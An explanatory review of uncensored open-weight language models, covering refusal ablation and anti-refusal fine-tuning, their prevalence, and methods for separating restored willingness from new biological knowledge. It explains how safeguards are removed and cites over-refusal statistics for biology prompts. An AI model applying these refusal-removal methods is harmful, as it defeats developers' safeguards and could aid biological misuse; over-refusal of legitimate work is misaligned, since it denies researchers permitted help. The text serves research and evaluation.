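# Refusal removal and biological knowledge in uncensored open-weight language models

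## What is an uncensored open-weight model, and what is in dispute?

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of trained numbers it uses to turn a question into an answer. Anyone can download, run and alter the model. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most open-weight models are trained to refuse requests they treat as harmful, such as a request for help with a weapon. An uncensored model is a published version of an open-weight model whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed.

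Thousands of uncensored models are in circulation. Biosecurity researchers pay attention to them because large language models learn a good deal of microbiology and virology from their training text, some of it relevant to dangerous pathogens. How removing refusals affects biosecurity risk is disputed. It may change only how readily a model answers, or it may also change how much biological knowledge the model can provide. Even if it changes only how readily the model answers, it is unclear when that is enough to help someone do harm.

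### Where the knowledge and the refusals come from

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed it enormous amounts of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to improve its output whenever it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes this as the stage that gives a model its broad base of information. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue whatever text a user supplies, and it does not consistently refuse any kind of request.

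Developers train a model to refuse requests in the second stage, post-training. They show the base model examples of good answers, then reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes the large numbers of workers who teach models when and how to refuse.

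A model learns most of what it can say about biology in pretraining and becomes reluctant to say it in post-training. This division is rough. Bengio and colleagues also report that post-training accounts for a growing share of the improvement in models' abilities, so it affects more than what a model is willing to say.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add further defences around it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), for example, describes small separate AI systems that watch for risky biology requests and divert them from Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model. Someone who runs a downloaded model need not install such a filter. The trained refusals come with the download, but the user can alter them by changing the model's weights, which costs very little compared with pretraining. Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) cites an experiment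 in which less than $200 of further training left a 70-billion-parameter open model refusing only about 1% of the time. All popular open-weight models seem to be vulnerable. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers there and at the non-profit FAR.AI could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested.

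### Three kinds of uncensored model

Refusal ablation edits a model's weights, without further training, to remove the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity whose strength largely determines whether the model refuses. Enthusiasts call the resulting models "abliterated", and they have become the most common kind of uncensored model. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 of them in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public.

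Other producers train the model further on answers that comply. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, distinguishes two kinds of data used for this training. The first is ordinary question-and-answer material with the refusals deleted. The second is harmful content, meant to make the model better at producing more of it. The difference matters for biology because the first kind teaches compliance and probably little else, whereas harmful texts could also teach subject matter. Training on them would then begin to overlap with domain training, which is further training meant to make a model better at a subject.

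Some uncensored models are merges, which combine the weights of two or more models into one. People usually merge models that are good at different things, so an uncensored merge may inherit its compliance from one parent and its skill from another. If such a merge knew more biology than its uncensored parent, the obvious explanation would be that the knowledge came from the other parent.

Most of the uncensored files online are compressed copies, which other people publish after someone has uncensored the model once. Compression stores each weight less precisely, so the model takes up less memory and runs on cheaper hardware, but it does not remove refusals.

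### How many there are, and who makes them

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey published in September by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the fullest recent count. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for entries from January 2024 to early March 2026 and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 candidates. They found 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets for removing safeguards. That is an average of about 2.4 compressed copies per original, but a single producer's 192 originals account for roughly 1,800 copies. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters are the largest group, at 41% of all entries, because they run comfortably on a laptop or a consumer graphics card. The biggest open-weight models are more than a hundred times larger, and Hadley notes that researchers have removed refusals at that scale too, from the trillion-parameter Kimi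 K2.

These counts are rough. 10a Labs counted entries on the site, which may duplicate one another, and no human checked the AI classifier's decisions or measured its error rate. A year earlier, Lin and colleagues counted far more uncensored models, 11,598, but they included any model without proper safeguards. Their most popular example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has over 19 million downloads and is a base model that never had refusals to remove.

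The estimated growth in releases is more reliable than the estimated number. Producers released about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a tool that automates refusal ablation appeared, and about 338 a month after that. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published exactly one model. Mostly different people make the compressed copies, and that work is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. Businesses also take part, including a commercial AI service that commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it.

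What people do with these models is harder to observe, because developers receive no record of use on private computers. The closest thing to evidence is public software. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software 16% each. The researchers classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they are designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards, and the other 75% as ambiguous. The 25% is a share of software projects classified by apparent purpose, so it does not measure the rate of misuse, biological or otherwise. The listed purposes mostly involve computers and fraud.

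### Legitimate reasons for wanting one

Some users need a model that does not refuse for their work. People interviewed by Michigan Public mentioned cybersecurity research, catching criminals, and police simulations of possible terrorist attacks. Others object on principle to a handful of companies deciding what a model may discuss. People also often cite privacy, because a model running on their own machine sends no data to anyone. But an ordinary open-weight model offers the same privacy, so this is a reason to avoid hosted models and only indirectly a reason to remove refusals.

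The complaint most relevant to biology is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless or legitimate requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. It notes that a single refusal stops the whole run in an automated research pipeline. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that models, when asked directly, refused 7% to 74% of routine life-science tasks but only 1% to 62% of tasks that concealed a threat.

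Much of this over-refusal, however, comes from the filters around hosted models. In most of the set-ups in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, the provider's filter accounted for more refusals than the model did, and Weidener and colleagues attribute the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models more to how the models were accessed than to their weights. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting this to frustrate legitimate users. It says an update in August 2026 cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. A biologist can avoid such a filter by switching to an open-weight model, without uncensoring it.

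Open-weight models seldom refuse harmless biology questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models, all as released, on 144 biology prompts that any model should answer and 398 that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and the few that refused often were nearly all Anthropic's. On the risky prompts, refusal rates among open-weight models ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 47.1% for the larger gpt-oss. Over-refusal is therefore a weak reason to uncensor an open-weight model for biology. There is also less refusal to remove in this field than one might suppose.

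### Why removing one upload does not remove the model

Hosting sites sometimes take uncensored models down. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October Hugging Face removed one whose uploader had advertised it for cyberattacks. Other uncensored models from the same uploader stayed up.

Even a consistent policy could not remove every copy. By the time a site deletes an original, other accounts may have published compressed versions in several file formats, some of them on other sites. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had already spread to five other platforms. After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, an account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models remain elsewhere. No one can recall private downloads, and anyone who has the original open-weight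 model can uncensor it again.

Takedowns cannot recall a model that has been released, but they may still do some good. Bengio and colleagues think that they are a significant barrier to casual malicious users, who will not look for a copy elsewhere. Three accounts produce half of the compressed copies, so action against them would affect far more of the supply than action against the scattered producers.

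### Willingness, knowledge and uplift

A language model can fail to give useful help with a biology question either because it refuses to share what it knows or because it is willing to answer but lacks the knowledge.

A model's willingness is how often it tries to answer a request instead of refusing, and researchers measure it as the compliance rate. Its knowledge is what it can state or work out correctly when it does try to answer. The compliance rate doesn't measure knowledge. Marshall and colleagues, for instance, counted a reply as an answer if it supplied the kind of content the prompt asked for, whether or not that content was accurate. Removing refusals makes a model more willing to share what it already knows.

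Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than with the other sources they could use. Suppose the locksmith relents and explains how to open the trunk. There is no uplift if the stranger already owns the maker's leaflet with the same instructions, or is too clumsy to follow even a perfect explanation. Hadley uses the word slightly differently, for how much better a model's answer is than what a competent web search would return, and adds that "confident nonsense carries no uplift". That version is easier to measure because it needs no human participants, but it assesses only the text. In laboratory work, where much depends on practice, a better text might not help a person get further.

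### The two claims

The first claim is that removing refusals adds no biological knowledge. The developer of a popular removal tool described the general idea to Stokel-Walker by saying, "It turns a model into an answering machine." There is good reason to expect the claim to hold for refusal ablation, because the edit exposes the model to no new text it could learn from. There is less reason to expect it to hold for training on harmful content or for merges, which may add more than compliance. The claim also leaves open whether the edit damages what the model had already learned, and Hadley notes that uncensored models can perform measurably worse than their originals.

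The second claim is that removing refusals can still matter. It is compatible with the first, because a model that stops refusing gains no knowledge but may already know enough to help a user cause harm. Hadley argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat and that its willingness determines how much of that capability a user can reach. In a pilot test of 27 models on requests related to terrorism, 57% of all responses were full refusals, while two uncensored models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

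For biology, this second claim depends on three conditions that a compliance rate cannot establish. The model's answers must be correct and useful, the person must be unable to get the same information as easily elsewhere, and the original model must have refused to provide it. The results of Marshall and colleagues cast doubt on the last condition, since many open-weight models already answer most risky biology prompts as released. The first condition is becoming easier to meet. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

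## What does refusal ablation change inside a model?

Refusal ablation deletes a pattern from a model's internal activity. The claim that it adds no biological knowledge depends on the reasoning that a deletion seems unlikely to put new facts into a model, which is mostly right but needs some qualifications.

### Internal activity as a vector

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, in a request into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises in turn. These numbers are called activations. They depend on what the user typed, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one request to the next. In the Qwen2.5 family, the list has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model.

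Mathematicians call such a list a vector and often picture it as an arrow. The vector (2, 4) is an arrow that ends two steps to the right of its starting point and four steps above it. Many researchers suspect that models represent each concept as a direction, and that the arrow reaches further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present. Researchers have reported directions for truth, sentiment and humour, among others.

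Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that controlled refusal. They averaged the activations over a set of harmful instructions and over a set of harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. In all 13 open chat models they tested, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a single direction largely controlled whether the model refused.

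### Removing a direction, with two numbers

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers. The first is high when the model is about to refuse, and the second reflects how much biology the request involves. If harmful biology requests average (2, 4) and harmless ones average (0, 4), the refusal direction is the difference between them, (2, 0), an arrow pointing right.

Ablation removes the refusal direction from an activation by subtracting the part of the arrow that lies along that direction. For the arrow (2, 4), that part is (2, 0), so the result is (2, 4) − (2, 0) = (0, 4). The refusal number drops to zero and the biology number stays at 4. A harmless request at (0, 4) has no refusal part to subtract, so it doesn't change. Adding the direction turns (0, 4) into (2, 4), and the model then treats the harmless request as it would a harmful one.

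Removing refusal leaves the biology number unchanged here because the two directions are at right angles. Suppose instead that the refusal direction slants upwards, along the arrow (0.8, 0.6), which is one step long. The activation (2, 4) then extends 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4 steps along it. Subtracting 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.2, 2.4) leaves (−1.2, 1.6). Nothing remains along the refusal direction, but the biology number has fallen from 4 to 1.6. When a refusal direction overlaps with other content, removing it also removes some of that content.

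In both cases the arrow gets shorter, from about 4.5 steps to 4 in the first and to 2 in the second. Removing a direction never lengthens the arrow. In a real model, the arrow is described by thousands of numbers instead of two, so deleting one direction leaves nearly all the others available.

### The evidence from 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested models on 100 harmful instructions before and after removing the refusal direction. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusal rates, and the models produced unsafe replies. To detect refusals, the researchers searched the replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because a reply can avoid those phrases and still contain nothing harmful, they also had a separate model judge whether each reply was unsafe.

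They then added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, an altered Gemma model declined, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

The second experiment, in which adding the direction produces refusals, shows a closer connection to refusal than removal alone could establish. Deleting the direction might have stopped refusals only by breaking some general process that refusal depends on. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, such experiments are evidence that a direction influences refusal but do not necessarily reveal the entire mechanism.

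The researchers also showed that permanently changing the weights has exactly the same effect as subtracting the direction each time the model runs. The altered weights can no longer produce any activity along that direction. People can therefore publish an ablated model as an ordinary download.

The direction had strong but incomplete control over refusal. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, six edited models from the Llama-2 and Qwen families produced the harmful behaviour 61% to 80% of the time when run without their developers' standing instructions. Most of the 13 models scored about the same after editing as before on general tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, which is some evidence that the direction has little to do with what a model knows.

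### Why the edit should add no facts

The argument that refusal ablation cannot teach a model biology has three premises:

1. The edit only subtracts from the model's activity.
2. The direction it subtracts comes from the model's own activity.
3. No biological text enters the model.

If all three hold, anything correct that the edited model says about biology must come from what it had already learned.

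The first premise is true at the point where the subtraction happens, but later layers respond to what is left in more complicated ways. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, examined two refusal directions at right angles to each other. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers, although the arithmetic above implies that the other should be unaffected. A more familiar example is that subtracting the refusal direction from the activations makes a model write a page of text instead of a one-line apology.

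So removing a direction from the model can add to its output, but it is much less likely to add knowledge. Apart from the deleted direction, the later layers use the same weights as before. A new fact would appear only if the change happened to rearrange stored material into a correct statement that the original model could not have produced even when it did not refuse. Nobody chose the change with biology in mind, so it is far more likely to spoil a correct answer than to create one.

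The second premise needs a small correction, because people choose the requests used to find the direction. Those requests influence the result, but they contain no answers, and averaging reduces them to a single vector. Arditi and colleagues needed no examples of harmful answers. Wollschläger and colleagues did use sample answers, because they searched for directions by trial and improvement instead of averaging, but each model generated its own samples. The premise would be weaker for an edit tuned to raise a biology score. Picking the best of many edited versions could favour one that uses the model's existing knowledge better, or one that scored well by chance.

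The third premise holds for ablation by definition, because ablation involves no further training. The premise may not hold for a model labelled "abliterated" if the publisher also trained the model on harmful texts or merged it with another model.

The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that ablation gives a model no new source of biological facts. Ablation can still change which facts the model gives the user and how well it uses them.

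### Knowledge that refusals were hiding

A model may contain the answer to a question it refuses, and may output that answer after ablation. To a user who had seen only refusals, the model will then seem to have gained knowledge.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, examined this gap using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Of its 3,668 questions, 1,273 concern biology and the rest concern chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers tested two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, first with the four answer options and then with the same questions in open form.

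The models almost never refused when the questions came with answer options. When the options were removed, Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in about 1%. Each model tended to refuse certain questions in open form, but it answered those questions correctly in multiple-choice form about as often as the rest. Its refusals were therefore not a sign of ignorance, and refusal and knowledge can vary separately. The result does not prove that the model could have written out every answer it withheld, because choosing the right letter is easier than producing an answer unaided, and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

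The researchers then removed the refusal direction from Llama. The probabilities it gave to the answer letters stayed essentially the same, while its tendency to begin a refusal on the open questions fell. Both results fit the argument, but the multiple-choice result is a weak test of it. Llama's activity on those questions already lay almost as far from the refusal direction as its activity on harmless requests, so there was little to remove. Results from two small models are also limited evidence about the largest ones, and the measurements of the refusal direction were much weaker in Qwen.

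Refusals hid a modest amount of knowledge in this experiment, because even Llama answered about 90% of the time when asked openly. The more often a model refused before the edit, the more its answers can appear to improve afterwards.

A model may also still represent a request as harmful after it stops refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. In that work, when a user had suppressed the refusal, models could still represent the request as harmful internally. On this account, ablation mainly breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing.

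### One direction or many?

Wollschläger and colleagues later found that refusal can be controlled by regions of many directions, not just a single one. They describe these regions as cones, in which any mixture of the edge directions also controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although directions from the larger cones worked less consistently. They also found several directions that barely affected one another, and removing a few of these together suppressed refusal more than removing one. This suggests that a model has more than one mechanism for refusing.

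In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. These included refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a human being. The directions differed considerably, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The style of the refusal varied with the direction, so that one produced warnings about illegality and another produced short expressions of confusion.

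Their explanation is that the different kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, and that each kind also has its own features. This reconciles much of the earlier evidence. A single direction can control refusal because it acts on the shared core, even though refusal has more structure than one direction can describe. The shared core may itself depend on other things, such as the persona a model adopts. According to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steering a model towards a compliant persona also suppresses its refusals.

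Refusal may be so concentrated because of how developers teach it. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, points out that the example refusals in safety training tend to begin with the same few words, so each example pushes the model's activity in a similar direction. Labunets measured how widely the activity behind refusals was spread in a model with 1 billion parameters, on a scale where 1 means it all lies along one direction. The results were between about 1 and 3, even across 60 different requests. Labunets then trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using from 1 to 16 different openings for the refusals. More varied openings spread the refusals over more directions, and removing a single direction became less effective. This is good evidence for one cause in one small model, but it cannot be the only cause if some base models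 already refuse a substantial share of requests before safety training, as Joad and colleagues note from other research.

Subtracting five directions adds no more biological knowledge to a model than subtracting one. But each additional direction may overlap with something useful, so subtracting it may also remove some of what the model needs for other tasks. The damage also depends on how precisely the directions are chosen. Wollschläger and colleagues designed their search to leave harmless answers unchanged, and the directions they found did about 40% less damage on a test of truthfulness than the averaging method did.

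Models refuse for several reasons, which matters more directly for biology. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that warranted refusal for other reasons. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise separates the direction for harmful questions from those for unclear questions and for questions beyond the model's knowledge. Withholding an answer and admitting ignorance are thus partly separate inside a model, and an edit aimed at the first may leave much of the second intact. If an edit removed both, the model would start guessing at questions it had previously declined for lack of knowledge. Its answers would look more knowledgeable, and some of the guesses would be right, even though the edit had added no knowledge.

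### Models that reason before they answer

In the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the choice between refusing and complying had to come before the first word of the reply. Many newer models write a long passage of reasoning before they reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) investigated whether the choice is already made when the reasoning begins.

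Researchers gave 1,946 harmful and borderline requests to four open reasoning models. For each request, a model wrote five passages of reasoning, then five replies after each passage. Replies that followed the same passage agreed with one another much more than replies that only shared a request, so the reasoning helps determine whether the model refuses. In one small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of reasoning often determined the result for requests the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In the smaller gpt-oss model, the decision formed more gradually.

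Removing a refusal direction made all four reasoning models comply more, but the effect was less reliable than in models that do not reason before answering. It also noticeably weakened the four models' reasoning ability. Refusal seems to be more entangled with other abilities in the reasoning models.

Ablation can also have a larger effect on how a model uses its knowledge if the model reasons before answering. Before the edit, gpt-oss's reasoning on one drug-laboratory request established that the request broke the rules, and then stopped. After the edit, the reasoning included the possibility that the user might be a scientist and went on to work out an answer. An edited model could similarly combine several biological facts into a conclusion that the original never wrote down because it always stopped first. The conclusion would be new to the user, but the edit would have added no knowledge,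 since the original model already had the facts and the ability to connect them.

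## How can a test tell restored willingness from new knowledge?

If ablation stops a model from refusing questions it could already answer, a test that counts only correct answers will show an improvement, just as it would if the model had learned something. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure willingness and knowledge separately.

### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on long-form questions about biological threats, using an AI grader to mark the answers against detailed rubrics. Human experts score roughly 20%. The released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. The OpenAI researchers then trained a version to comply and to do better at biology, and it scored higher than the experts. They attribute the gains partly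 to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability, but because the released model's refusals put its score at zero, the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Ablating refusal can raise a model's test score without adding any knowledge. Suppose a model could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but refuses 90 of them, regardless of difficulty. It answers the other 10, gets 6 right and scores 6%. After ablation it answers all 100, gets 60 right and scores 60%.

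One remedy is to report refusals separately. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new open-weight model, does this for one test of advanced biology. It gives the accuracy over all replies, the accuracy excluding refusals, and the refusal rate. For three other biology tests in the report, any reply that does not match the reference answer counts as wrong, so a refusal would look the same as a mistake.

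Excluding refusals can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, of which the model can answer 40 correctly, and 50 hard ones, of which it can answer 20. If it refuses all the hard questions, its accuracy excluding refusals is 40 out of 50, or 80%. After ablation it answers everything and gets 60 out of 100, or 60%. It appears to have lost knowledge, although its knowledge has not changed. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the questions that both versions answered, but that leaves out the questions the original refused, which are of most interest.

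### WMDP-Bio

Another approach is to ask questions that models seldom refuse. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, suits this because its questions are close to dangerous knowledge but are themselves harmless. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They chose facts that a person would need before reaching the hazardous material, facts from neighbouring topics, and facts that form one component of the hazardous material. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed any that seemed sensitive.

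Some evidence suggests that a model's score on the harmless public questions in WMDP-Bio reflects its hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones. When the researchers used a technique called unlearning to suppress the models' hazardous knowledge, scores on both sets fell together. This evidence is limited to those two models, which date from 2024 or earlier, the larger with 34 billion parameters.

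Low scores are more informative than high ones. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a sequence of steps.

### Reading an answer the model would not give

Multiple-choice tests also let researchers extract an answer from a model that would refuse. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compare only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and take the most likely letter as the model's answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to the opening of an apology, 6% to B, and 4% to the other three letters combined. It would almost certainly refuse in conversation, but the test records B. If ablation removes the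 apology and B is still the most likely letter, the score does not change.

These probabilities are an imperfect guide to what a user would see. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared them with the text that chat models wrote and found that the two often disagreed. It questions the method particularly for sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. The method is also a problem for models that reason before answering, because the first letter comes before any reasoning and so reflects only what the model can recall at once. A careful study would also let both versions write out their answers and check that the two methods lead to the same conclusion.

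### Measuring willingness on its own

A test that provokes few refusals cannot measure willingness, so Dombrowski and colleagues measure it with a second question set, which has 283 open-ended requests related to biological weapons. One AI model wrote the requests, and another removed those it considered safe. Because the set has no answer key, an AI judge assesses only whether each reply complies.

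Compliance is also a matter of degree. Weidener and colleagues sorted replies into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-responses. On their riskiest prompts, nine of 18 leading models often hedged but still helped. In a yes-or-no count, a cautious half-answer could score the same as a complete one, so an edit that made half-answers complete would not show up. The researchers also recorded the reasons models gave, which helps isolate willingness by separating "I should not" from "I cannot".

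Compliance rates are a poor guide to risk among models that almost never refuse. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) audited 32 models and found two groups that both refused almost nothing but differed more than tenfold in measured biological risk. Capability predicted risk even after the analysis controlled for refusal rate.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two measurements by multiplying them:

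effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP-Bio × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference between this product for a model without its safeguards and for the same model as released.

A model with an accuracy of 0.75 that complies with 4% of dangerous requests has an estimated dangerous capability of 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the estimate rises to 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.71. The safety gap is the difference between the two estimates, about 0.68. This more than twentyfold increase comes entirely from the model's greater willingness to comply.

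If accuracy also changed, the gap could still be divided between accuracy and compliance. For example, if accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.78, the final product would be 0.78 × 0.95, or about 0.74. Without that rise it would have been 0.71, so the extra accuracy contributed only 0.03. Anyone who publishes a safety gap should therefore publish accuracy and compliance with it, because readers cannot tell from the product alone which one changed.

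Multiplying them also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless test questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product will be too high if models are less accurate on the dangerous ones. Epifantsev and colleagues found that models knew the answers to questions they refused roughly as well as they knew the rest, which is mildly reassuring, but those questions were also harmless ones from WMDP.

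### Subtracting the guesses

A model that knows no biology will still get about 25% of four-option questions right. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Rearranging this gives

*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

An accuracy of 0.75 therefore corresponds to knowing about 67 questions in 100 and guessing the other 33, of which about 8 turn out right. The correction matters much more for weak models, as these invented examples show:

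| Model after refusal removal | Accuracy | Compliance | Raw product | Share known | Corrected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Strong | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The weak model looks more than half as capable as the strong one by the raw product, but is less than a third as capable after the correction. Even the model that knows nothing would have a raw safety gap of 0.23 if its compliance rose from 4% to 95%.

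Even this correction is too generous, because a model can beat blind guessing without knowing the biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42% for the same strategy and adds that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. The weak model in the table scores below both figures.

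O'Brien and colleagues also showed three larger models the answer options without the questions, and the models still scored between 50% and 55%. Some of that score reflects real knowledge, because a model can sometimes work out the missing question from the options, as *BenchMarker* (2026), a study of flaws in multiple-choice tests, points out. The allowance for guessing should therefore be above 25%, but the options-only score doesn't directly show how far above.

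Changing the test deals with shortcuts better than adjusting the formula does. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. One of their ordinary models scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest. They also built a version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer when it follows the question without the other options, adjusted for length. Other tests make lucky guesses rarer. In one that Reflection AI used, the model must select every true statement from a list of four to ten, with no partial credit, so a blind guess succeeds at best about one time in 16.

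Shortcuts distort a comparison between two versions of one model less than they distort a single score, because both versions can use them. But they also make a real change in knowledge harder to detect. If a third of the questions need little knowledge, a gain or loss in knowledge will barely change the scores on that third.

### The controls a convincing study needs

The most basic control is to test the same model before and after the edit, with identical questions and settings. Otherwise a difference may only reflect the choice of model, since a recent uncensored model could easily outscore an older original. Small details of the test setup can also affect scores. Reflection AI noticed that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the grading software treat clear answers as missing. An edit that changed this behavior would change the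 score without changing the model's knowledge. A merged model has to be compared with every model that was merged into it.

A second control is to remove a random direction instead of the refusal direction, which shows how much of the effect any comparable disturbance would produce. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that random edits left refusal rates unchanged in two models but made the smallest model it tested noticeably more compliant. The same control is useful for test scores. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.7% as released and 66.2% without its refusal direction, a gain of five questions. Removing a random direction instead produced a gain of two. This comparison, with some allowance for chance, helps avoid mistaking the five-question gain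 for new knowledge.

Another option is to compare the ablated model with the base model, which exists before developers train in refusals. If the ablated model outscores the released version but not the base model, the knowledge most likely dates from pretraining and later training obscured it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who argue that further training usually adds only a "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. The comparison is less useful if the ablated model also outscores the base model. Post-training can improve a model's abilities, so the released version may already have been more capable than the base model before anyone removed its refusals.

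Base models also have less practice at answering questions in the form a test expects, so their scores can understate what they know. O'Brien and colleagues checked for a similar problem in their experiments with models trained on text with dangerous biology filtered out. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions that excluded the relevant biology. Scores on the harder WMDP-Bio questions rose by only about two percentage points. Studies of anti-refusal training need the same check, because examples of compliant answers may teach a model how to present an answer as well as to stop refusing.

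Unlike ablation, training can also expose a model to the test questions. WMDP-Bio has been public since 2024, and anyone can include it in a training set. Wallace and colleagues included its questions in their biology training data, so a high WMDP-Bio score from the resulting model could reflect memorized answers. A study of a further-trained or merged model needs questions that the model cannot have seen.

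Finally, experts should grade written answers. Without them, a fluent but wrong answer may pass as knowledge, and an uncensored model may sound more authoritative than the original if its answers no longer include caveats. Graders should not know which version wrote which answer. Many studies use AI graders instead because they are cheap and consistent. The three AI judges that Weidener and colleagues used agreed closely on whether a model had refused, and nearly all of their serious disagreements concerned the type of refusal. But recognising a refusal is much easier than spotting a subtle error in a laboratory method, and an AI grader may make the same errors as the model it is grading.

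### Why multiple choice reveals little about laboratory skill

In a multiple-choice question, the correct answer is among the options and the model has to recognise it. Someone working in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, think of possible causes, and decide what to try next, without a list of options to choose from.

Some tests come closer to this. In one, Wallace and colleagues asked scientists with doctorates to write down procedures they had used themselves that were not available online. The scientists then introduced an error into a step, described what would happen, and asked what had gone wrong. Many of the errors concerned physical details that people usually learn by doing. Versions of gpt-oss that did very well on written biology questions were still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures.

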